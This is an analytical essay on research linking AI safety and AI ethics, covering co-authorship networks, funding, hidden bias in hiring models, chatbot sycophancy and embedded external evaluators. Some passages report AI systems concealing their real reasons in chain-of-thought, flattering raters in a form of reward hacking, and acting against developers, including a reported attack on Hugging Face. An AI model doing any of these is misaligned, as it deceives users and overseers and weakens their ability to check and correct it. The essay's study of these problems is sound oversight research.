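By the researchers' definitions, a pure safety author has never written a paper containing an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never written one containing a safety keyword. The two could not have written a paper together, because it would have had at least one keyword from one of the lists. If the researchers had included only pure authors, homophily would be 100 per cent, not 83.1. They must therefore have counted authors who used both kinds of keyword as safety or ethics, probably according to which kind they used more.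 They describe the 83.1 per cent as collaboration between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but it seems to measure collaboration between people who lean the same way.

The mixed label is also imprecise. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", and the ethics list includes "transparency". An audit that described "testing" a hiring program for bias could count as mixed without drawing on AI safety. The published figures don't show how many mixed authors wrote a paper in each field and how many only used words from both lists.

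### Is 83 per cent unusual?

Researchers usually judge a figure like this against a null model, a version of the data in which the pattern they are looking for has been scrambled. Roytburg and Miller used two null models. In the first, they kept every link and reassigned the labels at random. In the second, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network was clearly more divided than either.

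Shuffling the authors' labels makes this test too easy to pass. An author's label comes from the same papers that link the author to others, so co-authors tend to share a label whatever their preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author is labelled by the majority of their three papers. Two people who share one paper will have the same label 62.5 per cent of the time, rising to 75 per cent if they share two. Both figures exceed the 50 per cent baseline that shuffling the authors' labels would give, although nobody chose co-authors by field. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels. The real figure would probably still be above chance, but by less.

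Measurements of other neighbouring fields would also help show how divided these two are. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc cites Brazilian science, where 64.8 per cent of collaborations stayed within a discipline, but concedes that the numbers are not directly comparable. The comparison may even point the other way, because random pairing would keep half of all links inside a group if there were two equal groups, but only an eighth if there were eight equal disciplines. The 64.8 per cent could therefore be much further above chance than the 83.1 per cent. A better comparison would apply the same method to two technical subfields with no reputation for conflict, such as machine translation and speech recognition.

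### How many steps apart?

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a short chain of co-authors. If A has written with B, and B with C, A and C are two steps apart. Chains of five steps or fewer linked 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

| Pairs connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
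|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics authors seem to work in scattered groups, while safety authors form a tighter network. Roytburg and Miller compared cross-field pairs with the average for pairs within a field and found a difference of 2.4 percentage points at five steps. At seven steps, the difference was 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant.

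The average for pairs within a field, 19.3 per cent at five steps, is also below the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. Pure authors are therefore harder to reach than the average author, even from within their own field. This is probably because shuffling gives some safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to be better connected. If so, roughly half of the 4.6-point shortfall is unrelated to the boundary between the fields.

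### Does the connection depend on a few people?

The study's most quoted finding is that a small elite connects the two fields. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the best-connected people.

| Share of shortest chains through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
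| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 5 per cent of authors are on 88.1 per cent of the co-authorship chains between the fields. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 per cent, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network. A few people have a great many co-authors, and the shortest route between almost any two authors who haven't written together runs through them.

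A smaller map of AI safety alone shows the same pattern. Social science doctoral students built it from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors. More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to one connected network, held together by people who had worked at more than one institution. These people made up under a tenth of all authors but over 60 per cent of the quarter of authors who most often linked others. Universities were also more central than AI companies, which counts against the view that AI safety is separate from academia. The sample may not represent the whole field, however, because the students chose the papers by hand from what practitioners treat as the canon. Readers pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers.

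When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the top 5 per cent's share of the chains between the fields fell by 37 percentage points in the real network. It fell by more in both null models, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links. These figures contradict their claim that connections between the fields collapse much faster in the real network than in the null models.

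The share of chains carried by the top 1 per cent of authors fell to zero after the researchers removed 100 of the best-connected authors, presumably because this removed everyone in the top 1 per cent, which is only about 46 of the 4,564 authors. The share also fell to zero in both null models, and the top 5 per cent still carried 81.8 per cent of the real chains. Plenty of routes therefore remain between the two communities, contrary to bradleclerc's reading that they become "completely disconnected".

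The abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of *papers*, but the table ranks *authors*. The version Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026 still has this mismatch, although the caption now specifies authors.

One result does support their account. Homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent as they removed the best-connected authors. Prolific authors are more likely than others to work across the boundary, so losing them would leave the fields more divided.

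### Which parts of the two fields?

The study covers the more technical side of both fields. FAccT, AIES and a third specialist conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 1,461 of the 6,442 papers, so at least half of the pure ethics papers must have come from general computer science conferences. Roytburg and Miller did not include law reviews, sociology journals or reports by campaign groups, where much research on surveillance or labour appears. They also left out preprints and online forums, where independent safety groups publish much of their work. Including these sources would probably show a wider gap, since people who publish only in law reviews have few occasions to meet people who publish only on safety forums.

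"Safety" is also broader here than what existential-risk funders usually mean by it. One example of a safety paper in the language model's instructions was a paper on a new way to make chatbots produce less harmful content. Many of the researchers grouped under safety may never have applied to Coefficient Giving or thought much about extinction.

### Do their papers discuss each other?

Researchers who never write papers together may still read and argue with one another. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for signs of such exchange in 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They released the study in March and revised it in October. Both had helped choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness grants in 2025.

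They had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, from 1 (never) to 4 (as its main topic). Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high and anything lower as low, so each paper fell into one of four groups.

| Type of paper | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
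|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Of the papers, 95.4 per cent were disengaged from the other field. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to it, and most of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Few papers were openly hostile. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, but only 26 did so, compared with six safety papers. The research literature contains far less fighting than social media or the quarrels of 2023 would suggest.

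The scoring was strict. An ethics paper that used a technique from AI safety got the lowest engagement score unless it also discussed safety as a field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", a recent attempt to bring social science into safety research, although they call it a natural candidate for bridging the two fields. Most papers in any discipline don't discuss neighbouring fields, so it is impossible to tell whether 95.4 per cent is high without the same figures for another pair of fields.

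### How reliable were the scores?

The two researchers checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare types, plus 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. Agreement was modest at first, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Where scores differed, the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they were convinced. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and 163 papers remained in the rare types.

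The later figures are not an independent check, because the raters had already seen the model's arguments. People may change their minds after reading a fluent explanation, even when their first judgement was better. A third rater who had not seen the explanations could have tested for this.

The main result would probably hold up in such a test. Even if the model had classified all 100 randomly chosen papers correctly, up to about 3 per cent of the nearly 3,400 papers it called disengaged, or around 100, could still belong in other groups. Reclassifying them would lower the disengaged share from 95.4 to about 92.5 per cent. The comparisons between rare types are much less reliable. If raters moved six more safety papers into confrontation, that field's confrontation rate would double.

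### What both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share more subjects than their lack of contact suggests. Both study how to explain an AI system's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, how systems handle data unlike their training data, and how to prevent misuse. They usually approach these subjects differently. For example, an ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher looks inside the model for the computation that produced the answer.

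The two fields come closest on human values. Safety researchers have methods for training a system on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are. About a third of the papers with high engagement dealt with moral reasoning or with training systems on human preferences, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers for each topic. A fifth of the disengaged papers covered technical work on robustness, meaning a system's ability to cope with noise or attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

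The gap between the fields is a missed opportunity, because one field's safeguards can affect the other's concerns. According to one paper in the sample, methods for making language models less toxic have biased them against marginalised groups. Another paper contains a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either property alone.

The wording of the two fields' papers has also grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. This could reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it could also result from researchers using the same chatbots to help write their papers.

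Their safety sample, like Roytburg and Miller's, covers much more than catastrophic risks. It includes work from Google Research and Meta as well as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The most frequent risk was poor modelling choices, with 282 occurrences, compared with 34 for systems that resist being shut down.

### What citations would add

Co-authorship misses some contact between the fields, because researchers can learn from each other's papers without writing one together. Citations would record some of that learning. Because they show who cites whom, they could also show whether safety researchers read ethics papers more than ethics researchers read safety papers, as the 60 and 75 per cent figures might indicate.

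A citation count would need to allow for the size of each field. If safety papers made up 10 per cent of the AI literature but received 2 per cent of the citations in ethics papers, ethics researchers would be citing them at a fifth of the rate expected by chance. The same calculation for other pairs of fields would provide the baseline that both studies lack.

Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations because they are noisy and their meaning is often unclear. A simple count would treat the 2023 pause letter's citation of *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors objected to the letter, as a friendly link between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's method could help, since a language model that reads the passage around a citation may be able to tell agreement from criticism.

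Some of the data already exists. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) used the full text and citation network of that conference's papers to study their topics and values. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) combined citation data with funding data. It reports that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular, and calculates what share of each paper's references had industry funding. Nobody appears to have done the same for existential-risk funders.

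### How to test whether money caused the gap

bradleclerc argues that the divide between the fields matches a divide between their donors, and concludes that "the funding architecture creates the research architecture". The match is real, but safety and ethics researchers also differ in training, methods and the conferences they attend, and any of these could keep them apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that private funding may be one of the main causes of hostility between the fields, but they left it outside their study.

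The first step would be to record who paid for each paper, which is feasible because many researchers thank their funders in print. Researchers who searched about 2,300 safety papers from three large machine learning conferences found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 of them, or about 5 per cent. About 600 had a known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. These are minimum figures, because a general grant that pays a laboratory's salaries may not appear in its papers. Still, if most safety papers have no visible connection to these donors, their grants can't be the direct reason most safety researchers have no co-authors in AI ethics.

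Following the same researchers over time would show the effect of grants better than comparing funded papers with unfunded ones, because donors may pick people who already work only on safety. Suppose 12 per cent of grantees' new co-authors came from AI ethics before their first grant and 6 per cent afterwards, while for similar researchers without grants the share fell from 12 to 10 per cent. The grant would then account for a fall of about four percentage points, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

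Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would be better still, but the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition had only 37 winners, too few for that. Suppose 15 per cent of those who narrowly missed a grant went on to write with someone in AI ethics within five years, and a grant halved that to 7.5 per cent. A study would need about 275 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, so its records might contain enough close decisions if its managers kept the scores of rejected applicants.

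FTX's collapse in November 2022 allows another test, because many research groups lost promised money for reasons unrelated to their research. If donors' money had been keeping safety researchers away from AI ethics, those who lost it should have started working with ethics researchers more often than those whose donors stayed solvent. ChatGPT's release the same month complicates the comparison, but it affected both groups. A bigger problem is that some groups, such as the Alignment Research Center, had other supporters ready to replace the money.

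All three designs would miss one important effect. Donors can widen the gap by funding newcomers who have never met anyone in AI ethics, even if no established researcher changes their habits. To measure this, researchers could compare people who narrowly got into a training programme such as MATS with people who narrowly missed out, and see who each group's co-authors were a few years later. They could also run the comparison on fellowships that Ford or MacArthur support. If those fellows became just as cut off from AI safety, the likely cause would be specialised funding in general, and effective altruism would deserve less of the blame.

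## When is a present-day harm treated as an alignment problem and funded?

In 2024 Cari Tuna, the president of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), responded to critics who said it funded work on AI's most extreme dangers but neglected current harms such as bias. "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks," she wrote in a statement quoted in TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024), adding that she was proud to support research on how AI systems work and how to make them reliable and safe. By then Open Philanthropy had given roughly $400 million to AI. On Tuna's view, bias matters partly as an early sign of a fault in the technology, which is a separate concern from the immediate harm to someone who misses out on a job because of a biased program.

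Existential-risk funders have supported research on several present harms, usually after researchers redescribed the harm as a failure to make a model do what its developers or users intend. For example, researchers have used hiring bias to test whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted, and have treated a chatbot's flattery as a flaw in how companies train it. This research can help people now, but it tends to leave out the employer, agency or company that uses the system. The same funders rarely pay for research on harms for which those institutions are mainly responsible.

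### Hiring bias and hidden reasons

In a 2003 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical CVs under different names to see how race affected applicants' chances. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies their method to chatbots, using men's and women's names. It treats the results as a social and legal matter and cites a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

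Safety researchers came to the same subject by asking how to supervise models. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A supervisor who reads it might catch a model planning something harmful, but only if the reasoning reflects what actually drives the answer. *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* warned that it often does not, because models can produce plausible explanations for answers they reached in some other way.

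Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, connected alignment research with a present-day harm, bias in hiring. They had language models screen job applicants and changed only the details that signalled race or sex. When the prompt was simple and told the model not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

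Race and sex never appeared in the models' reasoning. For one of the models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which the decision flipped when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. Even in these cases, the stated reasons for both decisions sounded neutral.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the models. As a language model reads a CV, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts that signalled different races, and did the same for sex. The difference between two averages gave a direction, u, along which the model told the groups apart. If b is the midpoint between the groups along u, they replaced each activation v with

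v − (v·u − b)u

This moves every applicant to the midpoint along u and leaves the rest of v unchanged. In four open models, it cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

Karvonen acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy but doesn't name the programme. The study closely matches what the funder was looking for in 2025. One of the starred topics in its $40 million *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was the practical use of methods that look inside a model. The funder observed that such methods had rarely beaten simpler ones on real tasks. In Karvonen's study, these methods removed a bias that written instructions had failed to remove.

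The study did not cover a whole hiring process. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they mostly left out detailed job descriptions, compared only Black applicants with white applicants and men with women, and did not test for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. A fairness researcher would also ask whether the employer should screen people with this software at all and whether a rejected applicant can appeal.

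Whether this bias counts as misalignment is also debatable. AI companies have worked to stop their models discriminating against women and minorities, so the bias could be an accidental overcorrection. But a company might also be content with the bias if it protects the company from the accusation it fears most, that its model discriminates against those groups. The model would then be doing roughly what its developers wanted, even if an employer who relied on it broke the law.

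In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for hidden bias. One language model reads a few sample applications and suggests features that might sway the tested model's decisions. The software then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and compares the decisions. A feature counts as a hidden bias if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the tested model cites it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

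The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They again found hidden preferences for women and minority applicants, as well as preferences that earlier studies had not covered. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved loans 3.5 and 4.8 percentage points more often when the application suggested good English.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in a model's decisions, and leave it to a later auditor to judge whether a shift is unfair. An auditor would begin by asking whether a bank that used such a model would turn away immigrants who could repay their loans. MATS, which Coefficient Giving helps fund, supported the two lead researchers' work on the study. Another member of the team had a grant from OpenAI's programme on aligning very capable AI, and a British public research council also contributed funding.

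The same question comes up in fairness research. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in the answers. Researchers could present a study like this to a funder as work on either fairness or supervision, with few changes to the experiment.

### Flattery and delusion

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) traces this to training, in which companies favour responses that users rate highly and that keep them talking. Sycophancy is a nuisance for most people, but it can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations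 left people convinced of outlandish ideas. It also uses a mathematical model to show that flattery could mislead even a perfectly rational user. If so, companies can't blame the problem entirely on users' vulnerability.

A chatbot's flattery can be described as an alignment problem, in which the chatbot is rewarded for approval and has learned to get it by flattering users. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals included "reward hacking of human oversight", in which an AI system tricks the people who rate it into giving scores it doesn't deserve.

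In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test from the chat logs of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They split the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and showed a model each conversation up to one of the user's messages. The model wrote the next reply, and a second model judged whether it showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings. The researchers returned to the original log for the next test, so every model faced the same history.

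| Model | Replies showing delusional behaviours |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |

Moore and colleagues found no reliable link between these behaviours and a model's size or release date across the models they tested. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the larger Gemini 2.5 model did worse than the smaller one. Conversation length mattered more. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm in users who had expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent. Small differences between models mean little, because the judging method matched human ratings only 77.9 per cent of the time.

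The lead author, Jared Moore of Stanford University, had a doctoral fellowship from the Future of Life Institute. The institute offers these fellowships to build a community of existential safety researchers "free from financial conflicts of interest". It now asks new fellows to promise half their pay to charity if they join a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind within two years of finishing. But OpenAI and Google, whose models *DelusionEval* tested, also supported the paper, as did the US National Science Foundation.

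Testing a model on its own can miss harms caused by the product around it. In the original conversations, 86.2 per cent of replies showed delusional behaviours, compared with 50.3 per cent when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, although GPT-4o had written most of the originals. Much of this gap was to be expected, because the researchers had picked the conversations for having gone badly. But they think some of it may come from features of the product, such as a memory of earlier chats or the company's hidden instructions. A company could therefore release a safer model and still harm people through a memory feature or a design that keeps them talking.

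*Rethinking AI Psychosis* raises a different objection, arguing that most accounts of sycophancy focus too narrowly on false beliefs. *DelusionEval* partly avoids this by also scoring how a chatbot presents its relationship with the user, but it does not examine why a person turned to a chatbot or whether a doctor or friend was available.

### Human feedback and benchmarks

Training a chatbot on human feedback requires people to rate its answers. If raters cannot tell good answers from ones that only look good, the model may learn to give the latter. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* invited work on better techniques for training on human feedback, to address what it called the "inadequate feedback problem".

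Present-harms researchers have studied a different problem with the same kind of work, the low pay of many people who do it. Better rating techniques would not necessarily raise their wages. The Heising-Simons Foundation, which is not an existential-risk funder, supports Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League through a programme on technology's effects on society. In describing these grants, the foundation mentions a "dependence on poorly paid workers from the Global South".

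Existential-risk funders have paid for better benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems, but not for work on the harm that first raised concerns about benchmark quality. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru had to replace photo collections that could hide errors on darker skin. Safety researchers also worry that weak tests make a system look better than it is, but they worry most about tests of dangerous abilities. Coefficient Giving funded Percy Liang of Stanford to create Cybench, which measures how well a model can hack, and supported LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to check for biological risks before a model's release.

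Liang also co-wrote *DelusionEval*, whose acknowledgements do not mention Coefficient Giving, perhaps only because nobody asked it for money. Still, a test of hacking ability obviously fits Coefficient Giving's programme, while an applicant would have to explain how a test of harm to mentally ill users relates to catastrophe.

### Where the harm sits

These cases suggest, as a rough rule, that existential-risk funders may pay for work on a present harm if the fault lies in a model's behaviour, can be measured, and could matter more as models become more capable. These funders seem much less likely to pay if the fault lies in the institution that uses the model.

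Suppose a welfare agency's software flags 1,000 claimants as likely frauds, and 100 of them are. The agency immediately stops all 1,000 payments, so 900 honest people lose their income. A model that made half as many false accusations would still leave 450 honest people without that income. The agency could spare all 900 without changing the software by investigating before it stopped any payments.

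Such a case would struggle to win funding under Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals. The funder was worried about AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them", whereas the welfare software works toward the goal the agency gave it, though badly. The funder also warned applicants that it might ask how their proposals related to its two main concerns, which were keeping control of AI systems about as capable as people and of systems far more capable.

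Errors in face analysis show why capability matters. They are in the software's behaviour and easy to measure, but the companies sharply reduced them within about a year of the first audit. A funder could reasonably expect ordinary product development and some pressure from auditors to fix the rest. Hidden reasoning is more worrying for the future, because a model that conceals why it rejected an applicant might also conceal why it weakened a safety test.

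That argument is about what could happen. Funders have not required proof that hidden bias grows as models improve, and neither study of hidden bias shows that it does. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden biases in a model trained to reason at length as in a similar model without that training.

Measurement also depends on access. A researcher could in principle count wrongful fraud accusations as precisely as biased hiring decisions, but would need the agency's records and perhaps a court order to get them. Anyone with a modest budget can test a commercial model for hiring bias by sending it thousands of invented CVs. Safety funders may therefore favour work on models partly because researchers can do it without an institution's permission.

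### Exceptions

Moore's fellowship looks like an exception, because *DelusionEval* found no consistent sign that the harm grows with a model's size. But the fellowship supports a doctoral student rather than this study, so the institute may have chosen Moore for other work. A more capable chatbot might also be better at persuading a vulnerable person, even if it doesn't flatter more often.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness track is a clearer exception. In 2024 it supported Foxglove's lawsuits and Emma Pierson's research on inequality, although many of the harms they address arise in institutions. Discrimination was one of the track's subjects, so applicants did not have to present such work as alignment research. The rule therefore describes calls for safety research better than it describes existential-risk funding as a whole.

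### Credit and context

Critics can see this pattern as appropriation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when AI ethics and AI safety work in parallel without engaging with each other, researchers in one field may "rediscover" the other's ideas and fail to cite them. They also warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke the other field's concerns as cover while leaving their own priorities unchanged. A reader could fairly suspect that Tuna's remark was an example of this, since Open Philanthropy had no programme on discrimination when she made it.

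The complaint about credit is weak for the studies of hiring and delusion. Karvonen and Marks cite *Gender Shades*, the 2003 experiment with CVs and early research on bias in language software. They also explain that their method developed from attempts to remove protected attributes, such as race and sex, from a model's internal representations. Other researchers have since used similar techniques to stop models refusing requests, so safety research used an idea from fairness research before it was applied to hiring. Moore had already presented a study of chatbots as therapists at FAccT in 2025. However, these are only a few papers, and most papers in either field do not discuss the other.

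Being cited also doesn't bring in funding. A researcher who has spent years studying discrimination may have to present it as a problem of supervision to win a safety grant, and may end up dropping questions about employers and the law. Open Philanthropy did make it easy to apply in 2025. It initially asked for only 300 words, encouraged people who had barely thought about its topics to apply, and offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million. That would have helped a fairness researcher with a study of hidden bias much more than one who wanted to investigate a welfare agency.

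Defenders can reply that shared problems are getting money they might not otherwise have had. An employer can use Karvonen and Marks's published code to reduce bias whatever the funder's motive, and an applicant who is treated fairly benefits just as much. A funder with a specialised aim can also reasonably leave work on institutions to others. Coefficient Giving says it probably has blind spots and would like other donors to correct them.

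The complaint about missing context is harder to answer, because describing a harm as an alignment problem can change what counts as a solution. In the university admissions test, Arcuschin and colleagues found no hidden biases in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok usually mentioned an applicant's background, sometimes as a point in the applicant's favour, so the software set aside 87 per cent of the features it might have tested. The researchers note that the underlying biases still exist. A supervisor would learn more from Grok's reasoning than from the other models', but that would not help an applicant whom Grok marked down.

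## Do audits, incident reports and liability rules built for present harms help govern catastrophic risk?

Of the accountability tools, incident reporting most clearly serves both present harms and catastrophic risk, because officials can log a wrongful arrest and a runaway AI agent in much the same way. The other tools only partly help with catastrophic risk. Auditors of advanced AI need the same independence as auditors of hiring software, but they can learn little about unprecedented disasters by counting errors. AI companies adopted model cards, short public documents on how a model performs, but not the equivalent documents on training data. Courts can order compensation for either kind of harm, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to pay it, so orders that stop a practice early and laws that protect whistleblowers matter more.

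### Algorithmic audits and outside access

Algorithmic audits grew out of civil-rights work. American fair-housing groups sent matched Black and white applicants to the same landlord and compared the answers, and in 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. University researchers did much of the early work, and they did not need a company's help. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, ran photographs through products already on sale.

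But many websites' terms of service forbade such testing. Sandvig and other researchers sued the US government in 2016 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2020 a federal court found that their planned tests would not break the main federal hacking law. That ruling should also reassure safety researchers who probe public chatbots.

Tests of finished products miss some of the dangers that most worry existential-risk funders. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model could act against its developer while staff are using it internally, long before release, or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems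 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before any final version existed for outsiders to test.

The case for giving auditors deeper access to AI systems draws partly on AI ethics. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues presented in 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. But the report traces many of its proposals to independent auditing in other high-stakes industries, so safety researchers could also have found them outside AI ethics.

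### Who decides what an auditor may publish?

People who audit AI for present harms already know that audit rules can leave much to a company's discretion. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

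Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The evaluators' announcements describe several arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cover two of the four groups OpenAI chose. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out the terms at Anthropic for METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

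| Evaluator | Company | Length | What the company can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Eleven weeks | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information; staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't verify |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information; all results on models OpenAI uses only internally |

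All three evaluators can tell readers when a company's restrictions have affected their conclusions. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI also may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The fourth group, Goodfire, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked more like contract work than an independent assessment.

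METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed a review altogether but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review drew only on a report Anthropic had written, while the later team had seen internal data and interviewed about fifteen staff. Redaction rights therefore matter most when auditors have access to information the company wants to keep private.

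On 27 November Byrne, the chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that it could not share the omitted information because doing so might speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, arguing that commercial secrecy was a reason to keep the full report from the public but not from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

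Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bank examiners work for public regulators, can demand documents by law and usually keep their reports confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish but has no legal power to demand documents or order changes. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October, the company can require redactions only within set categories, but it decides what falls into them, a discretion similar to that of New York's employers.

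OpenAI's critics complain mostly about access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the evaluator groups seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen over time.

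An employer in New York usually pays the firm that audits its hiring software, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset its client. Transluce and METR have partly avoided this problem. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This kind of independence depends on donors, because someone else has to pay the auditors' salaries.

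Auditors can use these rules for both present harms and catastrophic risks. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. An auditor of welfare software could use the same standard to list every record the agency refused to hand over and explain how each refusal affected the findings.

### What a clean test can show

The statistical methods used to audit present harms transfer less well to catastrophic risk than the rules do. If a hiring program favours one group by 12 percentage points, an auditor can usually detect the gap from several hundred applications. A catastrophe would be rare, and perhaps no model has ever caused one, so an auditor would have few or no cases to measure.

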